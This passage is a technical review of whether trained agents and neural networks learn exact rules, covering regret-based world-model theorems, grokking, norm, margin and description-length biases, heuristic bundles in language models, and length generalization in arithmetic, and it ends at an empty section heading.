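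An experiment by Richens and colleagues had already suggested that low average regret might be enough. They trained agents on random trajectories through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the worst-case theorem guaranteed nothing. Yet the models recovered from the agents' choices had a low mean error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents handled deeper goals. However, the environment was small, and random exploration probably covered most of it.

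### What a small mean error can hide

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If the mean error is 0.047, 94 of the estimates (4.7%) could be completely wrong, giving 1 for a transition that never happens or 0 for one that always does, while the rest are exact. The same mean error could also come from 940 estimates (47%) being off by 0.1 and the rest being exact.

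The bets give a tighter limit on complete errors. To be completely wrong about a transition, the agent has to choose the worse bet at almost every threshold, which means a regret of nearly 1 on that transition. With an average regret of 0.02, the agent can therefore be completely wrong about only about 2% of transitions, or 40. The theorem doesn't determine which 40, so they could include the ones that matter most.

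A mean error can also be small because most transition probabilities are small. For each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states sum to 1, so with N states they average 1/N. An agent could always bet "at most k" and then move at random. Random movement would keep bringing it back to every state, so it would complete its n attempts. Where its bet is the worse one, its regret is 1 − F(k)/(1 − F(k)), which is never more than 1 − F(k). The sum of 1 − F(k) over all k is the expected number of successes, nP. There are n + 1 thresholds, so the average regret on each transition is at most P, and the overall average is below 1/N.

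With 50 states, this agent's average regret is below 0.02, so it meets the condition in the worked example. But it behaves the same way whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices contain no information about them. The theorem still holds, because the estimate is 0 for every transition and the mean error is 1/50, or 0.02, which is within the bound of 0.047. Low average regret is therefore good evidence of a model only if it is well below 1/N, which is 0.001 for 1,000 states. The worst-case premise excludes this agent, because the agent almost always loses when k is 0 and n is large, unless the transition is impossible.

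Nayebi's theorem bounds the average error across transitions, but its proof first bounds the error for each transition, using only the agent's regret on bets about that transition. If that regret averages 0.02 over 10,001 thresholds, the estimate of that transition's probability is off by at most about 0.047, however badly the agent does elsewhere. A developer who cares about certain transitions can therefore give more weight to bets about them, just as oversampling raises the disagreement mass of two rules.

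The average also has to include the theorem's bets, which may be rare or absent in training. Regret is never negative, so if these bets make up a share r of the training goals, the average regret on them is at most the overall average divided by r. With r = 1%, an overall average of 0.0002 guarantees an average of at most 0.02 on the bets. If training never includes them, low training regret puts no limit on the regret on these bets.

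### Agents that see only part of the state

In many environments the agent receives only observations, such as camera images, and different states may look the same. Nayebi therefore replaces transitions with tests. A test specifies a series of actions and an event in the observations that follow, and the agent bets on whether the event will occur. By the same lemma, low average regret means that the agent rarely bets wrongly on tests with a large margin. If the average regret is 0.02 and half of the tests have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent bets wrongly on those tests at most 6% of the time.

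This is weaker than recovering the probabilities. An agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 60% or 90%, so even perfect bets do not reveal which is right. Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Repeating this with K evenly spaced lottery chances shows roughly where the agent switches, which gives an estimate of the probability. The mean squared error of that estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.02, the bound is 0.0425, or a typical error of about 0.2.

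Low regret also constrains memory. Suppose that two histories end in the same observation but require opposite bets, both with a margin of at least γ. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it bets on the event with the same probability q, so it is wrong with probability q in one case and 1 − q in the other. These sum to 1, so its average regret over the two is at least c(γ)/2, which is one third when γ is 1/4. An agent with low average regret can therefore confuse such histories only rarely.

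Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion from a worst-case premise. Their agent acts in one of several environments without being told which. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and every near-optimal strategy is likely to pass through that state, the agent's memory there must distinguish the two environments. They assume near-optimal performance for every goal in every environment, so the conclusion covers every such pair, even one the agent seldom meets. Nayebi's weaker assumption limits only the total probability of confusion.

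Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the regret bound on every goal but allows random choices. The regret must then be below ½, because an agent that chose its bets by tossing a coin would never exceed that and would reveal nothing. The theorem recovers the transition probabilities of the hidden states even if the agent can observe nothing, because the goals refer to those states. The best strategy is to choose the more likely bet and then move at random, so the agent needs to know the hidden probabilities but not which state it is in. Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent does not need to know the underlying world if the goals refer only to observations.

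In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead recover the dynamics of the observations. They assume that the agent is optimal on a rich class of goals and that the environment can be reset, which lets an observer probe the agent repeatedly after similar histories.

### Distinctions that no goal tests

In response to complaints about missing structure, Nayebi argues that no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. If two states differ in a way that affects no goal, an agent that ignores the difference loses nothing, even under a worst-case premise. The theorems of Richens and colleagues also recover only what their family of goals makes relevant.

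*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) examines how little an agent may need to know about its environment to achieve a single goal. It considers strategies that assign one action to each state, and starts from complete ignorance of the transition probabilities. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5^20 strategies, each equally likely to be the best one for a given reward. Learning which one is best provides 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits of information about an environment with 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent can be perfect at one task with a very incomplete model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) also studies partial models, and aims to make an agent's search more efficient by accounting for where a language model falls short as a full model of the world.

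Nayebi's answer is sound for distinctions that no goal tests, but it does not settle what happens when goals test a distinction only rarely. A worst-case premise gives rare and common tests the same force, whereas an average gives rare ones very little. Nayebi's own result for tests that fall into separate blocks makes this explicit. For each block, the probability that the agent's memory confuses two histories that a test from that block would separate is at most

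2δ̄ / (r × c(γ)),

where r is now the block's share of all tests. With an average regret of 0.02 and γ = 1/4, a block with half of the tests has a bound of 12%. For a block with 1% of the tests, the formula gives 600%, which rules out nothing. Lowering that to 12% would require an average regret of 0.0004. Training exerts little pressure to get there, because even complete failure on the rare block adds at most 0.01 to the average.

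## When the exact rule is the cheapest one that fits the data

When a mistake adds almost nothing to the average loss, whether it survives training depends on other pressures. The optimistic view is that training favors simple solutions, so it will find the exact rule when that rule is simpler than every other rule that fits the examples. Whether the exact rule is the simplest depends on the task and on how simplicity is measured. Researchers have worked out the consequences of four measures: parameter norm, margin, description length, and the share of parameter settings that produce a given function.

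### Parameter norm

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to weight decay favouring more efficient circuits. A circuit here is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers, and it is more efficient if it produces larger scores for the same parameter norm. After a network has fitted its training examples, larger scores still reduce the cross-entropy loss by making the answers more confident, but weight decay penalizes the larger parameters needed to produce them. If a memorizing circuit and a general one both answer the training examples correctly, training can lower the total loss by shifting parameter norm to the more efficient circuit.

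For grokking to occur, the general circuit must be more efficient than the memorizing circuit and slower to form. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues removed each condition in turn. When the general circuit was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both circuits formed equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

Nanda and colleagues' argument about capacity then applies to norm. Memorizing each new example requires more norm, but a general circuit needs no more if it already answers that example correctly. Varma and colleagues conclude that there is a critical dataset size at which memorizing and general circuits are equally efficient. They tested this on addition modulo 113, training networks on random answers to produce pure memorizers. For a given score, the memorizers needed more norm as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule needed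 the same norm throughout. The networks varied a good deal, and the most efficient memorizers were more efficient than some of the general circuits.

The theory also predicted *ungrokking*. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table until they answered every pair correctly, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs collapsed to nearly zero. The collapse came at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. The networks lost the rule, even though it still fit the reduced data, because memorizing that data now incurred a smaller penalty.

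Near the critical size, training can also produce a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, 83% in one case. Many others stayed at that level for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully, and the researchers suspect that the six would also have done so with more training.

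One earlier result does not fit the theory easily. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the table for modulus 53, and only those with stronger weight decay generalized. If the critical size does not depend on weight decay, stronger decay cannot have made the rule preferable to memorization. It may only have sped up the switch to the rule, in which case the networks with weaker decay needed more training time.

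For exactness, the theory's main limitation is that it compares the rule only with memorizing. Varma and colleagues state that their explanation relies on there being no intermediate circuits. Multi-digit addition has many, such as adders that look back only a fixed number of columns for a carry. By the theory's reasoning, a new example makes a circuit less efficient only if the circuit gets it wrong. A ten-digit adder that looks back seven columns gets about one in ten million random sums wrong, so more data barely reduces its efficiency.

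### Grokking without weight decay

The best-known run by Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, so the theory is incomplete, as Varma and colleagues accept. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue in *When Data Falls Short* that neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm is a primary cause of grokking.

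A "teacher" network trained on 35% of the addition table modulo 113 until it grokked. "Student" networks then trained on addition modulo 107, with a loss that partly rewarded them for matching the teacher's output probabilities. With only 20% of the new table, students generalized even without weight decay, and their weight norm kept rising. Without a teacher, networks given that much data did not generalize within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay.

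The rising norm does not refute the efficiency claim, because Varma and colleagues compare two circuits that produce the same scores, not a network with its earlier state. Without weight decay, larger scores keep lowering the cross-entropy loss, so the norm tends to rise whichever circuit produces them. Suppose a network starts with a norm of 30, and reaching a certain loss takes a norm of 40 with the rule and 60 by memorizing. If the network learns the rule, its norm rises to 40, even though it has found the solution with the smaller norm. A better test would compare the network's norm with that of a memorizing network at the same training loss.

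The teacher also changes the problem, because it already encodes the structure of modular addition and its probabilities give the student information about every possible answer. A preference for small weights therefore need not be the only thing that leads the student to the rule. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the table without a teacher, those with weight decay grokked, while those without it had not done so after 15,000 steps. Their results refute the claim that the weight norm must fall for a network to generalize, but they don't establish whether the rule has a smaller norm than other solutions with the same loss.

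### The largest margin

A related measure is the *margin*. On one example, it is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and a network's margin is the smallest of these differences over its training set. Larger parameters inflate every score, so margins should be compared only between networks with the same parameter norm. The maximum-margin network has the largest margin for its norm or, equivalently, the smallest norm for its margin. In a broad class of networks, the solutions that minimize training loss plus a penalty on the norm approach the maximum margin for their norm as the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero.

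Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, calculated the maximum for addition modulo an odd prime p. Given a and b, each neuron in their network calculates (u(a) + v(b))² and adds w(c) times the result to the score of each answer c. With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest possible margin at a norm of 1 is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1)).

Every network that reaches it adds by means of waves, with one frequency in each neuron and every frequency present somewhere.

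Each neuron uses one frequency because dividing the same norm among several would reduce its average contribution to the lead. Let u, v and w now stand for the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's three sets of weights. If the phases are aligned, the neuron's average contribution is proportional to the product uvw, summed over its frequencies, while the norm limits the sum of the squares. If that sum is 1 and the neuron divides it equally among the three strengths of a single frequency, each strength is 1/√3 and the product is 0.192. If the neuron divides the same sum equally between two frequencies, each strength is 1/√6 and the two products add up to only 0.136. The network as a whole still needs every frequency, because its margin depends on the closest wrong answer.

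The proof uses a norm that cubes the length of each neuron's weights before adding them up, which He and colleagues describe as non-standard. When Morwani and colleagues instead trained ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the neurons came close to the predicted pattern, typically with about 90% of their power in one frequency.

A more important restriction is that the theorem assumes training on the full addition table, where any network with a positive margin is exact by definition. So the theorem explains why training produces waves rather than other exact solutions, but not why a network trained on 30% of the table should fill in the rest correctly.

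György and colleagues studied maximum-margin classifiers trained on samples from their task, which is to decide whether one m-bit number is at least as large as another. If the training set contains every pair, the maximum-margin classifier is again exact, by the same formula as for one-bit numbers. The examples closest to its boundary, called *support vectors*, are the ties and the pairs in which the left number is smaller by one. Even when the researchers drew training sets only from the support vectors, which one would expect to be the most informative examples, the number of examples needed for exactness grew exponentially with m.

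Two-bit numbers show why, with seven support vectors: four ties and the pairs (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The leading bits differ only in (1, 2), which is 01 and 10 in binary. If the training set consists of the other six, the classifier with the smallest norm gives the leading bits no weight and compares only the last bits. It fits all six examples but gets four of the 16 possible pairs wrong, including (1, 2), where it classifies 1 as at least as large as 2.

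With m bits, there are 2^(m+1) − 1 support vectors, and again only one of them has different leading bits. For m = 32, a random draw from the support vectors picks that pair about once in 8.6 billion tries. A classifier trained on all the other support vectors would still be wrong on a quarter of all pairs.

The two results are compatible, since one concerns a full table and the other a sample. Together they suggest when minimizing the norm will give correct outputs on unseen inputs. In modular addition, every frequency affects every cell of the table, so the training pairs determine the weights needed for the unseen pairs. In the comparison task, some weights matter only for certain examples, and if those examples are missing from the training data, setting the weights to zero gives the lowest norm.

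### Training that undoes an exact solution

If the exact solution is not the simplest one that fits the data, training may move a model away from it even when the model starts there. Van den Broeck (2024), in *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, reports this for the simple logic problems on which BERT learned shortcuts. The experiment began with weights that carry out the exact reasoning algorithm, and further training by gradient descent destroyed that algorithm.

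György and colleagues explain that the cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps changing even a network that answers everything correctly. A linear classifier moves towards the maximum-margin solution for the sample, which may not be exact. The zero-one loss is zero at an exact solution, so training would not move the network away from it, but this loss provides no gradient to learn from. The hinge loss, which falls to zero once the correct answer leads by a set amount, might also preserve exactness, but György and colleagues consider it a poor fit for language models, which choose among many possible next words.

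This explanation extends a result about linear classifiers to a transformer, and nobody has confirmed that the result holds there. Van den Broeck gives no measurements and says the effect is not yet understood. Ungrokking is better documented, and it also shows that a model can lose an exact rule after learning it.

### Description length

A small parameter can hold a great deal of information in its decimal places, and a norm penalty ignores this. The *minimum description length* principle instead chooses the hypothesis H that minimizes

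|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the data D with the network's predictions. The second term is the cross-entropy loss in bits, so |H| acts as the penalty.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compares a hand-built LSTM with trained ones on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as aaabbb. The hand-built network counts the letters and predicts the correct probability of every next symbol, however long the string. The other LSTMs were of the same kind but were trained on 950 strings with at most 21 a's. The best of these failed on the string with 73 a's, while the hand-built network passed on every length up to the test limit of 1,500.

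The exact network is not an optimum of the training objective when that objective is cross-entropy loss alone, or cross-entropy loss with the usual penalties on the absolute values of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2). Better optimization of these objectives would therefore lead away from the exact network. The exact network is an optimum when the penalty is description length.

The longest training strings, which have 21 a's, show how minimizing description length differs from using a norm penalty. In the process that generates the data, another a follows with probability 0.7, so the correct probability of a b after 21 a's is 0.3. A network that treats 21 as the maximum and predicts b with certainty would encode each of these strings in log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7, fewer bits, but it would fail on every longer string. Adding this limit shortens the total description only if the network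 can store the limit in fewer bits than it saves, which is hardly possible when such strings are rare. Under a norm penalty, slightly adjusting a few weights to add the limit may barely increase the penalty.

The encoding represents each weight as a fraction. The weight 1/10 takes about 13 bits. The weight 1,117/50,000 is smaller and its L2 penalty is 20 times lower, but it takes about 57 bits.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six artificial languages. For each, they started from a recurrent network that predicts the correct probabilities. An evolutionary search then made random changes to the weights and connections and kept the networks with the lowest total cost. The following table shows how far the test loss of the selected network was from the best achievable:

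| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | Size limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| a's, then equally many b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

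Description length did best throughout, but it did not always preserve exactness. For parentheses and brackets, the search replaced an exact network of 579 bits with an inexact one of 327, which saved 252 bits on the network and added only 9 to the encoding of the training data. If the inexact network stayed 2% worse on further data, as it was in the test, a training set about six times as large would have given the exact network the shorter total description. For the fragment of English, the search chose a network less than half the size of the exact one. The smaller network encoded the training data equally well but gave at least one permitted continuation a probability of zero.

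Description length also had a smaller advantage when the search could change only the weights. In that setting, every penalty kept the network within 0.2% of the best achievable loss on the two languages made up of runs of letters.

Of the measures in these experiments, description length most often favours the exact rule, but gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot minimize it directly because it jumps when a weight changes slightly. Abudy and colleagues ran gradient descent with the other objectives on three of the languages, starting from exact networks, and the networks' predictions got worse.

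### The share of parameter settings

Henry and colleagues analyse a "guess and check" learner that has no explicit penalty. It draws parameter settings at random and returns the first that fits every training example. The learner is twice as likely to return one fitting function as another if twice as many settings produce it. The model is based on earlier work suggesting that gradient descent also favours functions that occupy a large volume of parameter space.

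Functions that a small network can compute occupy more of this volume because they leave most of a large network's parameters free. Suppose a two-layer transformer of width 512 has to compute something that a two-layer transformer of width 8 can compute. A small part of the large network must have the right weights, and the rest must not interfere with that part. Ignoring constant factors and the input symbols, this fixes about 2 × 8² + 4 × 512 × 8 = 16,512 parameters. The large network has about 2 × 512² = 524,288, and most of the others can take any value.

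Let B be the number of parameters that must have particular values, and |F| the number of values that each can take. At least a share |F|^(−B) of all settings then computes the target. A setting with an error rate above ε fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). Once e^(−εN) is much smaller than |F|^(−B), most of the settings that fit have an error rate below ε. Henry and colleagues' precise condition, for success with probability 1 − δ, is

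N ≥ (B ln|F| + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

A small target lowers B and so reduces the number of examples needed, even if the network is large. But this guarantees only a low error rate. To exclude a shortcut this way, ε must be no larger than the shortcut's disagreement mass q, so N grows in proportion to 1/q, as in György and colleagues' lower bound.

The shortcut can also occupy more volume in parameter space than the exact rule. If the exact rule fixes ten more parameters than the shortcut and each can take 256 values, the shortcut may occupy up to 256^10, or about 10^24, times as much volume. Both rules fit the data until the sample includes an example on which the shortcut fails, and that single example eliminates the shortcut completely. The learner becomes exact from a small sample only if the exact rule leaves more parameters free than the shortcut does.

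### Bundles of heuristics in language models

Large language models learn arithmetic as a small part of a much broader task, and they often learn a collection of partial rules instead of one exact rule. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how several models answer short arithmetic problems. They found a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they account for most of the models' accuracy. This combination was the main source of accuracy from early in training, so these models did not first memorize and then switch to an algorithm, as a grokking network does.

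*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum while another computes the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is correct. This method gives the right sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, so it can be very accurate, or even exact, for short numbers without extending to long ones.

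Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add partly by rotation. A bundle of heuristics can therefore contain components that resemble the mechanism of a grokked network. Baeumel and colleagues propose that two other models look ahead only one column, which would explain why good components still fail when a carry has to travel further.

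The efficiency account does not predict which solution such models will learn. Varma and colleagues note that many circuits contribute to a language model's predictions, and that efficiency is poorly defined when none of them fits the training data perfectly. The bundles plausibly arise because each heuristic lowers the loss on common sums as soon as it forms, whereas an exact algorithm helps little until all its parts work together. Once the heuristics handle the common sums, the algorithm can lower the loss further only on the rare ones.

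### When cost favours exactness

Description length gives the clearest way to compare an exact rule with a shortcut, because it measures both the network and its errors in bits. Suppose that the exact rule takes Δ more bits to write down and saves an average of g bits per training example. It is the cheaper choice once the number of examples N satisfies

N × g > Δ.

Δ is small or negative when the parts that handle common inputs also handle rare ones. For example, each wave in a modular adder contributes to every sum, and a rule for passing on a carry works in every column. A learner therefore gains little or nothing by leaving out the rare cases.

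Exceptions that take extra bits to encode have the same effect. For example, describing the addition table modulo 113 with one cell changed requires the rule, about 14 bits to identify the cell, and 7 more to give its new value. If that cell is missing from the training data, the extra 21 bits don't improve the fit, so the regular table has the shorter description even though no example rules out the altered one. The same may apply to the faulty controllers that stop early, which need more states than the expert. An adder with limited lookahead, by contrast, needs no list of the sums it gets wrong, because they all result from one missing ability, and that ability may be hard to implement in a network with few layers.

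In such cases, the training data must include enough examples that the approximation gets wrong. Suppose that an exact ten-digit adder takes 100 bits more to describe than one that looks back only a few columns, and that each wrong answer adds 10 bits to an adder's total. The three-column adder errs on 0.31% of random sums, so the exact adder has the lower total after about 3,200 examples. It needs about 100 million to have a lower total than the seven-column adder. If a developer chose the training sums so that the seven-column adder got 1% of them wrong, 1,000 would be enough.

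## Whether a rule learned on short inputs holds at every length

An adder that is exact on every ten-digit sum can still fail on eleven digits. If the training examples go no higher than ten digits, the adder's behavior on longer numbers depends entirely on the learner's inductive bias. Grid controllers trained on traces of three-digit sums passed tests at 5,000 digits. The Neural GPU added long random numbers correctly but failed on sums that required long carries. Transformers have a poorer record, and theorists can now partly explain why.

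### Automata in a single pass

A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and moves among a fixed number of states. The parity automaton, for example, has two states and switches between them at every 1, so its final state shows whether the number of 1s is odd. A recurrent network can copy this procedure directly. A transformer with ten layers cannot perform 100 updates in sequence, so it has to do many of them in parallel.

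Before their flip-flop experiments, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that this is possible. One method treats each symbol as a map from states to states and combines neighbouring maps in pairs. After one round each map covers two symbols, after two rounds it covers four, and after seven rounds it covers 128. Parity allows an even shallower method, in which attention counts the 1s and the next part of the network looks up whether that count is odd. The researchers call these solutions shortcuts because they need far fewer layers than the input has symbols. Such a shortcut can be exact at a given length, unlike the faulty rules called shortcuts elsewhere in this debate.

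In one study, researchers trained transformers with up to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences, while an LSTM's stayed perfect.

The counting method explains how this can happen with parity. A random string of 100 bits contains 75 or more 1s about once in 3.5 million tries, and the networks were trained on at most a million strings, so they had almost no examples from which to learn whether 80 is odd or even. A random string of 200 bits contains about 100 1s, a count they had almost no chance to learn. If this account is right, the networks should also fail at the original length when a string has an unusual number of 1s, and Liu and colleagues found that they did. The pairwise method also has a limit,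 because seven rounds can combine at most 128 symbols.

The researchers fixed the fault by having the transformer write out each state before computing the next and by making its attention favour recent symbols. The transformer then carried out the recurrent procedure one step at a time and remained perfectly accurate on longer sequences.

### Adding longer numbers

Early training methods for addition barely generalized past the training length. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), which has transformers imitate the steps of a Turing machine, lists one earlier method that generalized from eight digits to nine and another from ten to eleven. Larger networks did not help much. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones.

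The best result on that list, from 40 digits to 100, comes from Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. They trained a transformer with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums. They wrote each number with its units digit first, so the network could compute the answer in the order in which carries travel. A letter in front of each digit marked its column. With the digits in their usual order, this turns 42 + 39 into a4b2 + a3b9. The network also used a position encoding called FIRE, which scales the distance between two symbols by the length of the input, so longer inputs don't produce distances outside the range seen in training. During training, they drew positions at random from a range longer than any training sum needed.

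Ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights were trained on sums of up to 40 digits. All ten reached nearly zero training loss and perfect accuracy at those lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely, with the best getting more than 98% right. Their performance at the training lengths therefore did not show which ones would extrapolate. In a further test, changing the order of the training data also made a large difference to extrapolation.

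The failures also differed from those of adders with limited lookahead. Errors were about as common with carries as without them, and most wrong answers had a single wrong digit. Zhou and colleagues used 102 column labels, so a number with 103 digits has no valid encoding, and this network could not be exact at every length.

*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) builds the columns into the position encoding and extends the task to sums of several numbers. Each digit gets two positions, one for its column, which is the same across all the numbers, and one for the number it belongs to. The network also writes out running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96 it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with the units digit first. As with the grid controllers, the designer supplies part of the procedure, here the alignment of the digits.

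### Failure in stages

A network can fail on longer sums even if its training data included every column step those sums require. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers. Schoolbook addition has 200 possible column steps, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1. The training set contains all of them, so three-digit sums require no new step.

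The first obstacle was the layout. The network got 92% of two-digit sums right in the training format, such as 49 + 07 = 056. When each number had an extra leading zero, as in 049 + 007 = 0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on these padded sums to 44%, but the network still got essentially no genuine three-digit sums right.

The next obstacle was the hundreds digit. The sum of two two-digit numbers never exceeds 198, so in the training answers this digit is always 0 or 1 and only records a carry. The network apparently learned it as a carry marker. After Shintani added examples aimed at this mistake, the network went from favoring the carry marker to favoring the true digit. Adding the same amount of data without such examples changed almost nothing.

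Even then, the network got at most 4.5% of three-digit sums completely right, because it often combined correct upper digits with wrong lower ones. Training on examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the pattern of carries. In a larger network with two layers, most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit. A final repair raised accuracy on the hardest sums (those above 999) from 66% to 82%.

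These networks are tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger ones. But the experiment separates whether a network has learned every column step from whether it applies the right step in the right place, which a single accuracy score combines. The network needs to do both, and training on two-digit sums does not teach it where the third column is.

### Multiplying longer numbers

Multiplication is harder for transformers even without a change in length. According to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with 2 to 12 layers got less than 1% of products of two four-digit numbers right after standard training. Researchers at the University of Chicago then added a training signal that helped a two-layer model carry intermediate values, and its accuracy rose to 99%. The model was evidently large enough, but standard training had not found the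 right parameters.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the usual layout, a row of digits, makes multiplication look harder than it is because one digit of the product can depend on digits far away. Wei instead arranges the products of individual bits in a grid, where each step involves only neighbouring cells. At each step, values move diagonally towards a column that collects them. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder of its value after division by 2 and passes half of the rest to the next cell as a carry.

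A network with 321 parameters learned this update from numbers of two to six bits. It applies the update repeatedly and rounds every cell to a whole number after each step. It made no errors on random pairs of numbers with up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length. Transformers and other networks that Wei trained on the same grid also learned the single step perfectly at the training sizes, but their accuracy fell to zero at larger sizes.

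Longer numbers can leave the local task unchanged because they add more cells but no new cell values. At each step, a cell in the collecting column adds a remainder of at most 1, at most 1 from the diagonal flow, and a carry from its neighbour. Cells start at 0 or 1 and can rise to 2 and then 3, but a cell containing 3 passes on a carry of only 1, so no cell ever exceeds 3.

The tests were less demanding than the lengths suggest. At each length above 16 bits, Wei tested only 50 random pairs. With 4,096 bits, the last values take 4,095 steps to reach the collecting column, and the runs settled after 4,106 steps, only 11 later. Few carries can have travelled far in that time, so the tests probably included none of the long carries that made the Neural GPU fail.

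### Current models on long arithmetic

Large language models have improved quickly at addition. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on random sums of up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

By late 2026, the best models were nearly perfect at much greater lengths. As a comparison for a system with certified arithmetic, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten other language models on 31 October. The larger ones could reason at length, but they had no tools and a limit of 32,768 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The table shows how many of 20 problems some of them solved at each length:

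| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Many of the low scores reflect the token limit. DeepSeek's model ran out of tokens on 17 of its 18 failures at 1,000 digits, and Gemini on eight of its 11. But in the seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both models finished well within the limit and gave answers that looked like their correct ones but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

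A perfect score on 20 problems is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, so it is only weak evidence that the rule is exact.

The errors of the 2025 models suggest why accuracy falls with length. For Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 63% and 92% of errors fitted one of two patterns. In one, the model shifted one number by a few places. In the other, it got a carry wrong in a column that summed to 9 or 10, just below or above the point where a carry begins. Bie and colleagues found that the carry errors behaved largely like independent accidents. If a model gets each of these columns wrong with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability

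(1 − p)^n.

About 19% of the columns in a random sum are of this kind. With an error rate p of 1% on each such column, a model would avoid carry errors in 83% of 100-digit sums but only 15% of 1,000-digit sums. Lowering p lets the model add longer numbers reliably, but accuracy still tends to zero as the numbers grow if p is any constant above zero.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a simple formula to describe how accuracy varies with input length. The formula fitted two models, but Gemini Pro's accuracy departed from it erratically. When Gemini Pro was prompted to follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy fitted the formula too. The researchers suspect that without such a prompt, the model uses different methods at different lengths.

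Sums with longer carries are not always harder. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model did best on constructed sums in which a carry passes through every column, getting 97% to 100% correct. They did worst, at 66% to 74%, on sums whose digits suggest a long carry that does not occur. A test made up only of long carries would have missed this weakness.

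### What changes when the input gets longer

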